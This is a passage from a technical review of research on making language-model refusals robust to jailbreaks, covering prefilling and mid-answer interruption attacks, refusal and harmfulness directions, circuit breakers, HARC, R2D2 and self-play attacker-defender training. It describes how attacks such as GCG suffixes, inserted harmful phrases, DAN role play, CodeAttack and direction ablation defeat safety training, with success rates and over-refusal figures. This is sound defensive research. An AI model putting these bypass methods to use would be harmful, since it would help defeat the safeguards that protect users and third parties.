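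In a prefilling attack, an attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, and some commercial interfaces have allowed it too. As the number of prefilled harmful tokens grew, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. Suffix attacks such as GCG exploit the same weakness through the prompt.

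The training data partly explain the weakness. The written refusals in the data never follow a harmful opening. Preference training that scores the model's own answers rarely covers this case either, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening that could be discouraged with a low score.

The proposed remedy is to add training examples that start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. This increased the divergence from the base model at later positions and often made the model more robust to prefilling, suffix attacks and repeated random sampling. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar change when direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, is done in stages. Averaged over three models, staged DPO suppressed the unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of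 unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. The resulting models also resisted prefilling better. Shallow refusals therefore result from particular data and training schedules, and a developer can change both without using an attacker during training.

### Interruptions later in the answer

Training a model to recover from a bad opening may leave it vulnerable to interruptions later. In *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*, Park and Kim (2026) let a model answer normally up to a chosen token, inserted a short phrase, and let it continue. The phrase was either harmful ("As a harmful assistant, here's a detailed guide on") or a refusal. Both substantially changed the rest of the answer in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The effect was strongest near the start but persisted throughout the answer, even when the model had already begun to refuse.

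They then timed the harmful phrase to arrive when the model's hidden state first looked like a refusal. On AdvBench, the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 92.1% for Llama, from 38.3% to 85.8% for Mistral and from 1.5% to 88.1% for Qwen. Even phrases with no harmful content raised Llama's rate to 26.3%, so part of the problem is that any interruption can stop a refusal the model has already started.

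Park and Kim measured how much the current last-layer vector "looked like a refusal" by taking its cosine with the difference between the average vector during refusals and the average during compliant answers. A higher cosine did not protect against the inserted phrase, and in Mistral the attack succeeded most often where the cosine was highest. This analysis could hide a modest protective effect, because it pools early and late interruptions and early ones work better. Even so, a hidden state typical of refusals doesn't guarantee that the refusal will continue, so finding a strong refusal direction in a trained model can't replace testing the model with attacks.

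### Small changes to the weights

The weights show a similarly limited change. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained small transformers on an artificial language in which every input names a task and the material to apply it to. Only the combination makes an input unsafe, as with "design a bomb" compared with "design a bicycle". The models first learned the language, then how to carry out the tasks, and finally to output a special "null" token for unsafe inputs. The artificial language also allowed the experimenters to build exact counterparts of known jailbreaks. One kind combines a safe task with an unsafe one. Another names a familiar task with a token missing from the safety data, as when a user translates a harmful request into another language.

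Jain and colleagues compared supervised refusal training, DPO and unlearning, which also lowers the probability of the unwanted answer. All three made small changes to the weights of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes every token separately. These changes moved unsafe inputs into the null space of the weights, the vectors that a weight matrix maps to zero.

A small change in weights can eliminate the output for an unsafe input while mostly preserving it for a safe one. Suppose a row of weights is (1, 1), a safe input is (1, 1) and an unsafe input is (1, −0.8). The outputs are 2 and 0.2. Changing the row to (0.8, 1) reduces the unsafe output to zero and the safe one only to 1.8. But if a jailbreak turns the unsafe input into (1, 0.9), its output is 1.7, and the next layer processes it like a safe input. Jain and colleagues found this pattern in their models,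 where the activations of jailbreak inputs were closer to those of safe inputs and so were largely unaffected by the change.

They checked the results they could on Llama by comparing the pretrained versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with the chat versions on 500 safe and unsafe instructions. The chat models had also learned to follow instructions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. The artificial models do isolate it, but they output a single token rather than a whole refusal, as a real model would. None of the three methods trained against an attacker, so the experiment doesn't show whether adversarial training changes the weights more.

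### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

A jailbreak can succeed because the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or because it recognizes the harm but answers anyway. To tell these cases apart, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those in the fixed markers that follow, which close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Hidden states cluster by whether the request is harmful at the end of the instruction, and by whether the model will refuse it at the markers. Subtracting one cluster's average from the other's at each place gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Adding each direction separately to the hidden states had opposite effects in a task designed to distinguish the two.

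The models refused harmful instructions considerably less often without the markers. The refusal rate fell from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama-3-8B, from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2-7B, and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2-7B. Part of what these models learned was therefore tied to a few fixed tokens that appear in every chat.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the two directions to examine three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B: the rewriting attack PAIR; DAN, which asks the model to play a character without rules; and CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task. They also computed both directions from the first 32 tokens of the answer.

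| Successful attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | present | suppressed | strong |
| PAIR | suppressed | present | strong |
| CodeAttack | suppressed | suppressed | weak |

Chua and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks work by suppressing one or both signals before the answer begins. The PAIR result does not fit this conclusion well, because those prompts activated the refusal direction and still got harmful answers. Park and Kim found that an active refusal direction later in the answer was also not enough to make the model refuse.

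The right-hand column is more encouraging for training. With DAN and PAIR, the content registered as harmful on the model's own vectors while the model was writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a similar result deep inside an answer. When the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn is inserted there, the hidden state at the marker separates harmful from harmless answers, and does so better the longer the answer has run. The answer's ordinary tokens give a much weaker signal. The model therefore often already has the information it needs to refuse late, and training only has to connect that information to refusing, which may be why fairly simple recovery examples help.

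### Three objectives on three base models

The way the training answers are written and the loss function applied to them can matter as much as the choice of prompts. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) applied three kinds of refusal training to the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Ra-SFT added written reasoning about whether the request was safe before each answer. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) used pairs of answers, training the model to imitate the better one and raising its odds relative to the worse one.

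They tested the models on 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and 420 prompts based on StrongREJECT. The StrongREJECT prompts came in seven forms, including the plain request, role play, and text with its vowels removed. The harmless prompts came from XSTest.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak ASR (%) | StrongREJECT ASR (%) | Over-refusal on XSTest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
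| Llama, SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama, Ra-SFT | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma, base | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma, Ra-SFT | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen, base | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| Qwen, SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen, Ra-SFT | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

Plain SFT had the highest over-refusal on every model and the highest StrongREJECT ASR of the three methods. Adding reasoning greatly reduced both on Llama and Gemma, but made little difference on WildJailbreak. Because the prompts were the same, the comparison isolates the effect of the answers' content fairly well, although the reasoning came from GPT-4o and therefore also added a stronger model's judgement.

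The ORPO results need more caution. Nguyen and colleagues describe their data as matched, but ORPO needs a better and a worse answer to every prompt, so they built a different set of 11,179 prompts from the original BeaverTails data. This set probably contained more safety examples and fewer ordinary ones, which could by itself have lowered the ASR. But that mix should also have raised over-refusal, which was instead clearly lower than under SFT on Llama and Qwen, and slightly lower on Gemma. So the contrast with a bad answer probably helped too, though the experiment can't show by how much.

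The safer models also seem to have lost some ability. On a 200-question sample of MMLU, Llama scored 35.5% after SFT, 31.5% after Ra-SFT and 28.5% after ORPO, though with so few questions, only the gap between SFT and ORPO is large enough to be informative. Changes to the data and objective reduced Llama's StrongREJECT ASR in the table from 34.3% to 1.2% without using an attacker in training. A study that compares adversarial training only with plain SFT may therefore be using the weakest available baseline.

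### What the three objectives changed inside the models

Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction at every layer of each trained model. In all three architectures, the directions from SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the one from Ra-SFT. The methods also differed in how the direction's strength, relative to the size of the activations, changed across layers. In Qwen, it peaked between layers 22 and 30 after SFT and ORPO and then declined. After Ra-SFT, it rose gradually, with no sharp peak.

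They take this as a sign that reasoning spreads refusal over more of the network. A simpler possibility is that, because the Ra-SFT versions of Gemma and Qwen always wrote out their reasoning before answering, whether they would refuse may not yet have been determined at the end of the prompt. A direction computed at that point would look weaker and different even if the eventual refusal were just as concentrated.

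To find the parts of the network that produce the refusal, they used activation patching. It runs the model on a harmful prompt, replaces the activation of one layer or component with its value on a harmless prompt, and measures the effect on refusal:

$$\Delta=\frac{L(\text{patched})-L(\text{harmful})}{L(\text{harmless})-L(\text{harmful})}$$

Here $L$ is the difference between the logits of the most likely refusal token and the most likely compliance token. If $\Delta$ is 1, the replacement alone gives the harmful prompt the same $L$ as the harmless one. If $\Delta$ is 0, the component has no effect on $L$, and if it is negative, the component works against refusal.

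How concentrated refusal is in a few components depends heavily on the base model. In Llama after SFT, the strongest effect came from one attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) in layer 30, which suppressed refusal, with a value of −0.33. After Ra-SFT, the MLP in layer 31 dominated, with +0.90, and after ORPO the effects were spread over several MLPs. These Llama results seem to support the theory that plain supervised training relies on a few components, but the Gemma results contradict it, because the effects after SFT were already spread evenly, between +0.24 and +0.47, over all the components tested. In Qwen, MLPs dominated after all three kinds of training. A study that finds refusal more spread out after adversarial training therefore needs to test more than one architecture to show that the training caused it.

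Nguyen and colleagues link these circuits to particular weaknesses, though the link is a correlation across a handful of models. The SFT versions of Llama and Gemma were especially vulnerable to attacks that work through meaning, such as role play, while Qwen remained vulnerable to encoded text. Adjusting a single attention head did not improve safety. It had little effect in the SFT version of Gemma, perhaps because the other heads compensated, and in Llama it led to repeated words and questions.

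### More varied refusals

The wording of refusals can also affect how easily someone removes them by editing activations. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, begins with the gradient of the loss on the refusal's first token $r$. With respect to the last-layer vector $\mathbf{h}$, it is

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\mathcal{L}=-\mathbf{w}_r+\sum_v p(v)\,\mathbf{w}_v$$

where $\mathbf{w}_v$ is the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of token $v$. If every refusal in the training set starts with "I", the term $-\mathbf{w}_r$ is the same for every prompt. Training then pushes all the harmful prompts in nearly the same direction, and someone who removes that direction removes most of what they share.

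Labunets measures how concentrated a set of vectors is by the stable rank of the matrix $M$ that holds them:

$$\text{sr}(M)=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\max_i\sigma_i^2}$$

with $\sigma_i$ for the singular values. For singular values of 3, 1 and 1 it is 11/9, or about 1.2, and for three equal values it is 3. When $M$ simply records which token each refusal starts with, the stable rank is one divided by the frequency of the commonest token. Forty refusals with the same opening have a stable rank of 1. Forty refusals spread evenly over 16 openings have a stable rank of 13.3, because the commonest opening occurs three times.

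Labunets tested how much of this variety reaches the hidden layers of OLMo-2-1B, an open model that had already had safety training. He fine-tuned it to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals that began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens. He stopped each run when the model refused at least 60% of the questions, then ablated the refusal direction. With more varied openings, the harmful-minus-harmless activation differences in the middle and later layers had a higher stable rank, and ablation removed fewer refusals. The same tendency appeared among harmful prompts in the model before this fine-tuning.

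This bears directly on the claim that adversarial training spreads refusal over more features. The five-feature example had only one harmful prompt, so removing the difference between harmful and harmless removed everything that distinguished the two. If many harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in many directions, ablating the average difference leaves part of each prompt's difference intact. Varied wording may produce such a spread with almost no extra effort.

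The evidence is still limited. It comes from one small model and a set of harmless questions, and the runs needed different numbers of steps to reach 60%. The effect of ablation also peaked in a narrow window during training, so a different stopping point might have changed the result. Labunets tested removing only one direction, and an attacker who finds a higher rank could try removing several. Any comparison of how well training methods withstand ablation should still include varied refusals, because otherwise the result may depend on how often "I'm sorry" appears in the supervised data.

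### Circuit breakers

A developer can add a loss on the model's internal vectors instead of changing the training examples. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced the best-known version. This method feeds the model harmful text and trains its hidden vectors away from those of the original model, aiming for a cosine similarity of zero. The later layers then no longer receive the vectors they would normally use to continue the harmful answer. Another part of the loss keeps the vectors for ordinary text and refusals close to their original values. Removing the refusal examples from that part made the model more robust but reduced its abilities.

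The training uses fixed harmful text and no attacker. It acts on the harmful answer itself, so it covers the later positions that ordinary refusal training neglects. In Llama-3-8B, a prefilled harmful answer changed the cosines as intended, so a developer can detect when the mechanism acts and stop the output.

The initial robustness claims for circuit breakers included attacks that can change the input embeddings by any amount. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) made a few simple changes to such an attack and reached a 100% attack success rate. Someone who can only type prompts can't use this attack, so circuit breakers may still help in a chat service. But the result shows that the earlier evaluation used too weak an attack.

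### Adding a loss for harmfulness and refusal

Chua and colleagues designed HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) around their observation that jailbreaks often leave one of the two signals active. For a harmful prompt, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the residual stream and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine with the refusal direction, each at its own token. The added losses are

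$$L_{\text{harmful}}=\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}}),\qquad L_{\text{harmless}}=\max(0,\,p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m$ is the level that both cosines should reach. With $m=0.5$, say, a harmful prompt with cosines of 0.6 and −0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.6, so training raises only the refusal signal. Nothing in the formula ties one cosine to the other. The coupling comes about because the same prompts push both up. Chua and colleagues apply the same loss to the first 32 tokens of the answer, recompute the directions every 200 steps as the model changes, and keep the usual loss on written refusals.

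The main comparison nearly isolates the effect of the extra loss, because the SFT model was trained on the same corpus of harmless conversations and harmful prompts paired with refusals. The experiments started from the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and tested four attacks: PAIR, CodeAttack, persuasive rewriting, and DeepInception, which nests the request inside a story.

| Training | Mean ASR (%): Llama / Qwen | Over-refusal on XSTest (%): Llama / Qwen | Mean ability score (%): Llama / Qwen |
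|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 43.0 / 63.2 | 10.9 / 9.1 | 66.8 / 71.4 |
| SFT | 15.7 / 25.7 | 23.9 / 33.9 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0 / 50.9 | 11.3 / 5.7 | 66.6 / 70.1 |
| HARC | 9.2 / 13.3 | 3.5 / 2.6 | 67.0 / 71.7 |

SFT alone achieved about 80% of HARC's reduction in attack success rate on Llama and 75% on Qwen. The two methods differed more in over-refusal, which more than doubled after SFT and fell after HARC. Adding a loss can considerably improve the trade-off between safety and over-refusal, using the same examples and no attacker.

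The coupling may not explain all of HARC's advantage over SFT. HARC also includes a KL term, absent from the SFT model, that keeps predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's. Chua and colleagues gave this term the largest weight in the loss. It could explain why HARC avoided SFT's rise in over-refusal and drop in ability. It doesn't readily explain why over-refusal on XSTest fell below the original model's level. A more likely cause is the loss term on harmless prompts, which pushes both signals down. An SFT model trained with the KL term would have shown how much of HARC's advantage came from that term.

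HARC had limited effect on CodeAttack. SFT raised the attack's ASR on Llama from 35.0% to 45.5%, and HARC lowered it only to 29.0%. CodeAttack prompts barely activate either direction, so the loss has little to amplify. Adding DPO to HARC reduced the ASR to 6.0% on Llama, but on Qwen it raised the mean ASR from 13.3% to 26.0%. Chua and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to defeat the coupling, and fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo it.

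### What remains for an attacker to add

Most of these gains come from tests with fixed prompts or attacks that don't target the defence. These gains can therefore explain an apparent advantage of adversarial training on similar tests, but not yet an advantage under strong adaptive attacks. Yu and colleagues found that plain supervised training did very little against GCG on Mistral. Neither Nguyen's team nor Chua's ran an optimised suffix attack on their models.

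Park and Kim come closest to filling the gap. They built training pairs by interrupting the model's own answers. One answer in each pair starts as a refusal until a harmful phrase turns it harmful, and the other starts as a harmful answer until a refusal phrase stops it. Preference optimisation then makes the second more likely and the first less likely. They compared this method on Llama with circuit breakers, ordinary preference training on safe and unsafe answers, and latent adversarial training (LAT).

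| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | ASR with a phrase inserted (%): AdvBench / HarmBench |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 92.1 / 61.3 |
| Preference training on complete answers | 82.1 / 40.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 39.8 / 29.7 |
| LAT | 5.2 / 10.3 |
| Training on interrupted answers | 4.4 / 1.6 |

Training on interrupted answers matched LAT on AdvBench and did better on HarmBench. But it used the same attack as the test, and LAT did not, so LAT's low rates are arguably more impressive. Park and Kim also collected new interruptions from the updated model before a second round of training, which makes their method close to adversarial training on the text of the answer.

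The training also reduced the success of other attacks. On Qwen, the success rate of prefilling on AdvBench fell from 84.6% to 0.0%, and that of an improved version of GCG on HarmBench fell from 16.3% to 2.8%. The improved GCG was already weak against Qwen before the training, so its result is limited evidence of how well the method resists a strong optimised attack. None of the trained models refused more than 11.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

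## Experiments with attacks on the training prompts

Text-level adversarial training can find attacks by swapping individual tokens, as GCG does, or by having a second language model rewrite the request in ordinary prose. A common objection is that the model learns to recognise the training attack and gains little robustness to others. Testing this requires a different kind of attack from the one used in training, and a comparison model trained to refuse the same harmful prompts without an attacker modifying them. Few experiments include such a model.

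### R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues named their method, with its continually updated pool of GCG prompts, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). It dates from early 2024, and its results are now mostly history, but later methods still define themselves against it. Its two losses on the attack prompts are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid x)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}=-\log p_\theta(r\mid x)$$

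where $x$ is the attack prompt, $t$ the harmful opening that the search tries to elicit, and $r$ a fixed refusal. If an attack has raised the probability of the harmful opening to 0.9, the first loss is 2.3. At a probability of 0.1 it is only 0.1, so this loss matters mainly for attacks that currently work.

Mazeika and colleagues trained the base version of Mistral-7B in this way and compared it with Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on the same base. Sorting the test attacks by how they work helps show how far the protection carries over. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) distinguish seven types. One type uses the target model's own probabilities or gradients to guide a search, as GCG does. The other six shuffle or garble the text, have another language model rewrite the request, spread the request over several turns, exploit a particular weakness such as poor handling of rare languages,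 rely on a human strategy such as persuasion, or mutate ready-made templates.

The table gives the ASR in percent on HarmBench's 200 standard requests. TAP is similar to PAIR but explores several lines of rewriting at once. AutoDAN also uses the model's probabilities to guide its search, but it produces readable text.

| Attack | Type | Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | Llama-2-7B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | – | 83.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
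| GCG (used in training) | guided by the model's probabilities | 90.5 | 0.0 | 34.5 |
| AutoDAN | guided by the model's probabilities | 97.5 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Persuasion | human strategy | 31.1 | 20.7 | 0.7 |
| PAIR | rewriting by a language model | 70.0 | 57.5 | 7.5 |
| TAP | rewriting by a language model | 83.0 | 76.5 | 5.5 |

R2D2 stopped GCG completely on these requests and AutoDAN in most cases, but did little against requests that another language model had rewritten. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may need to include several different attacks to give general protection.

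Zephyr is a poor control because it answered 83% of the plain harmful requests. It had hardly learned to refuse, so ordinary refusal training could have produced part of R2D2's improvement. Llama-2 chat, which had a great deal of safety training, resisted every attack in the table except GCG better than R2D2 did. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the attacker, because Llama-2 chat has a different base model and much more training data, but it does show that resistance to GCG is a poor guide to resistance in general.

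HarmBench also contains 100 harmful requests that come with a passage of background text. R2D2 answered 48% of these requests without any attack, but only 21% when GCG had added a string. Strings that GCG had found on other models reduced the rate to zero. For Llama-2 chat, adding a GCG string had the normal effect, raising the rate from 3% to 58%. R2D2 had probably learned to treat a meaningless string as a reason to refuse, as the objection predicts.

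R2D2 scored modestly lower on helpfulness than Mistral's own instruction-tuned version, with 6.0 compared with 6.5 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge. But MT-Bench consists of ordinary questions, so it can easily miss over-refusal. In later tests, R2D2 models refused harmless requests most often at the stage of training when attacks failed most often, and new GCG attacks worked again once the models had become more helpful.

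### Scaling up the attacker and the defender

R2D2 was a single run at one model size. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied how robustness changes as model size, the attacker's compute and the defender's compute grow. They used two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion).

Their adversarial training used models turned into classifiers for six tasks, such as recognising spam or telling whether two passwords match, and did not involve refusals. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct label into a wrong one. In each round they attacked a sample of training examples, added 200 of the attacked examples to a growing pool, whether or not the attacks had succeeded, and trained the model on 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean data. On several tasks, GCG's success rate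 fell from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds, and later rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust but more compute in total, because each round used more.

The attacker also benefits from compute. Success rates rose smoothly with the amount spent on the attack, whether or not the model had been through adversarial training. Howe and colleagues therefore compared the defender's training compute $D$ with the compute $A$ that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on the spam task. The relation is roughly

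$$A\propto D^{\,s},\qquad s<1$$

for every model size they studied. With $s=0.5$, for example, a defender who spends four times as much on training forces the attacker to spend only twice as much. If both sides double their budgets, the attacker gains. Larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour, so Howe and colleagues think that defence could become the cheaper side at some larger size. That is an extrapolation beyond their data. GCG is also an expensive way to find training attacks, and a cheaper method might change the slope.

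Howe and colleagues found that training the classifiers against GCG also protected them against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its suffix one token at a time. They then kept GCG but moved its adversarial string from the end of the prompt to a point 90% of the way through. Large models retained most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string was at the beginning of the prompt, no model was reliably protected, even though the search method was the same.

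For refusal, they tested only the released Qwen2.5 chat models, without further adversarial training, and found that the larger models resisted GCG better. But Mazeika and colleagues found no relation between size and robustness within any of six model families, so a developer can't rely on scale alone to make refusals robust.

### One model as attacker and defender

Several newer methods replace GCG with a language model that learns to write the attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request, and the defender answers the rewritten version without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A judge model labels whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. Reinforcement learning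 then makes high-scoring outputs more likely in each role.

If each part of the defender's score is worth one point, the defender gains a point for a harmless answer and loses one for a harmful answer. It gains another point for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses one for doing the reverse. Correct behaviour then scores 2, complying with a harmful request scores −2, and refusing a harmless request scores 0. The attacker receives the opposite score, so it does better when the defender refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one. The attacker may rewrite the request freely, but it loses points if a harmful request becomes harmless or a harmless one becomes harmful. Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmless, so that the defender can't win by refusing everything.

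Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe against every prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can improve its score by changing its behaviour alone. The proof assumes a simpler score in which any refusal is worth zero. The defender can then always get zero by refusing, so no prompt can push its score below zero at equilibrium. A model that refuses everything also meets this condition, so the theorem does not rule out over-refusal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training only approaches an equilibrium in practice, so the support for the method comes from its results.

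Liu and colleagues trained their control model with the same kind of reinforcement learning, but on a fixed set of attacks. The model writes its own answers and a judge scores them, so this differs from supervised refusal training. Comparing the two methods comes close to isolating the effect of renewing the attacks. The researchers also ran both methods with an added supervised loss on ordinary requests paired with the original model's answers. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B.

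| Training | WildJailbreak ASR (%) | HarmBench ASR, adversarial prompts (%) | DAN ASR (%) | Harmless XSTest prompts answered (%) | Win rate on ordinary instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 74.2 | 13.1 | 21.7 | 95.6 | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 96.8 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 97.1 | 21.0 |
| Fixed attacks, with ordinary data | 50.5 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 96.9 | 35.5 |
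| Self-play, with ordinary data | 37.2 | 6.4 | 10.6 | 96.3 | 38.1 |

Without the ordinary data, self-play roughly halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak compared with fixed attacks, without worsening results on XSTest. But both methods made the model much worse at following ordinary instructions. Adding ordinary data restored that ability but shrank self-play's advantage from 24 points to 13 on WildJailbreak and from 8 points to zero on DAN. The starting requests also came from WildJailbreak, so the largest gain appeared on the test most closely related to the training data. Self-play also trained on about 50% more samples, some of them in the attacker's role, which could explain part of the difference.

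Self-play slightly increased caution in a way the XSTest results don't show. On WildJailbreak's harmless requests that are phrased like attacks, the model trained on fixed attacks with ordinary data failed to answer 1.2%, and the corresponding self-play model failed to answer 3.1%. The problem was much larger in Llama-3.1-8B when Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning that normally precedes each move. The model answered only 53% of these requests without the reasoning, compared with 94% with it. Letting the model reason before it answers may therefore prevent much of the over-refusal that self-play would otherwise cause.

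The extra training time is small. Self-play alone took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks. With the ordinary data added, each method took about three and a half hours for Llama-3.1-8B, far less than R2D2 took for a model of similar size, although the hardware may have differed.

Liu and colleagues also attacked their models with three adaptive methods not used in training. On Qwen2.5-14B, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% and AutoDAN's from 17.0% to 10.5%. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%, and from 88% to 80% on the 7-billion-parameter model. Training on single rewritten requests thus helped against other single-request attacks but left the models vulnerable to attacks spread over several turns. These tests compare the trained models with the original ones and leave out the control, so they don't show whether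 training on fixed attacks would have worked as well.

### Keeping the attacks varied

An attacker that learns during training may settle on one tactic that works. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, even though the starting requests covered different subjects. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. Each time the defender learned to refuse one kind of attack, the attacker could gain by switching to another.

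In the same experiments, a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks soon gave almost no harmful answers to those attacks. It scored better on refusals there than the self-play defender, but worse on the separate benchmarks. This is fairly direct evidence, at least for reinforcement learning, that a model can learn to resist one set of attacks without becoming equally robust to others.

Letting both sides learn doesn't fully solve this. *MAGIC* (2026) treats the exchange as a game in which the attacker moves first and the defender answers, and argues that most earlier methods fell short because their attackers were partly fixed or prepared offline. *DACE* (2026) builds on it and names two ways in which such a game can still go wrong. The attacker can collapse onto a few successful strategies, and the defender can forget how to handle attacks it had already learned to refuse. *DACE* measures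 the forgetting between an earlier time $t_0$ and a later time $t$ by

$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{H}_{t_0}}\big[\text{ASR}_t(x)-\text{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{H}_{t_0}$ is the set of earlier attacks. If those attacks succeeded 10% of the time when the defender had just trained on them and succeed 25% of the time later, $F$ is 0.15. A low success rate against the newest attacks can hide such a loss, so a developer should also replay the old ones. *DACE* responds by rewarding the attacker for using different strategies and by mixing earlier attacks into the defender's training. Howe and colleagues' growing pool served the second purpose in a simpler way. R2D2's pool did so less well, because each update overwrote the previous version of a prompt.

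*CHASE* (2026) is the most direct test of whether variety in the training attacks matters. Its attacker has no jailbreak templates or examples to imitate and learns to rewrite prompts through reinforcement learning alone. *CHASE* reports that a defender trained only on these rewrites resisted five unseen types of attack, while an otherwise identical defender trained on one fixed family of attacks did not. This is evidence against the claim that models learn only the attack they train on. It fits the narrower claim that they learn whatever the training attacks have in common, which for GCG strings may be little more than their strange appearance. The experiment can't show whether the benefit came from the variety of the attacks or from finding them by learning, because the control's attacks were neither varied nor learned.

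### Generating prompts from harmful answers

A generator can also produce varied prompts without an opponent. Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training covers too few kinds of prompt, so they use a diffusion language model to generate more. This model can fill in missing text at any position, so it can start from a harmful answer and write prompts that might have led to it. For each harmful behaviour in HarmBench's training set, they generated 1,000 prompts, tried them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 that elicited the most harmful answers. This left 1,600 prompts out of about 100,000. In their full method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), an attacker then shifts the embeddings of these prompts during training.

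They also trained a model on the generated prompts alone. These prompts don't change during training, so this version is close to supervised refusal training on a rich collection of jailbreaks. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful behaviours. Best-of-N (BoN) resends a request many times with random changes to the text. "Inpainting" is a test attack using the same diffusion method as the training prompts. MixAT, another group's method, combines text attacks (here GCG) with shifts to the embeddings.

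| Training | GCG (%) | PAIR (%) | BoN (%) | Inpainting (%) | Any attack (%) | Harmless XSTest prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Embedding attacks only | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| DAT (both) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |

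Training on the generated prompts alone cut PAIR's success rate as much as training on embedding attacks did, and it caused less over-refusal. It helped less against GCG and hardly at all against BoN, which makes random changes to the text. Training on embedding attacks stopped GCG and BoN but not the diffusion-generated prompts. The two methods seem to complement each other, as Hu and colleagues argue.

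DAT's main result is an "any attack" rate of 36%, compared with 88% for training with embedding attacks alone. Nearly all of this drop comes from the inpainting attack, which closely resembles DAT's own training data. On the other attacks, the two models differ by no more than five points, which could easily be chance with 100 behaviours. The Qwen2.5-14B results are better evidence of transfer to other attacks. DAT reduced PAIR's success rate from 14% to 0% and BoN's from 11% to 2%, compared with embedding attacks alone. The DAT model also answered fewer of the harmless XSTest prompts (46.4% compared with 54.4%), so greater caution may explain part of the improvement.

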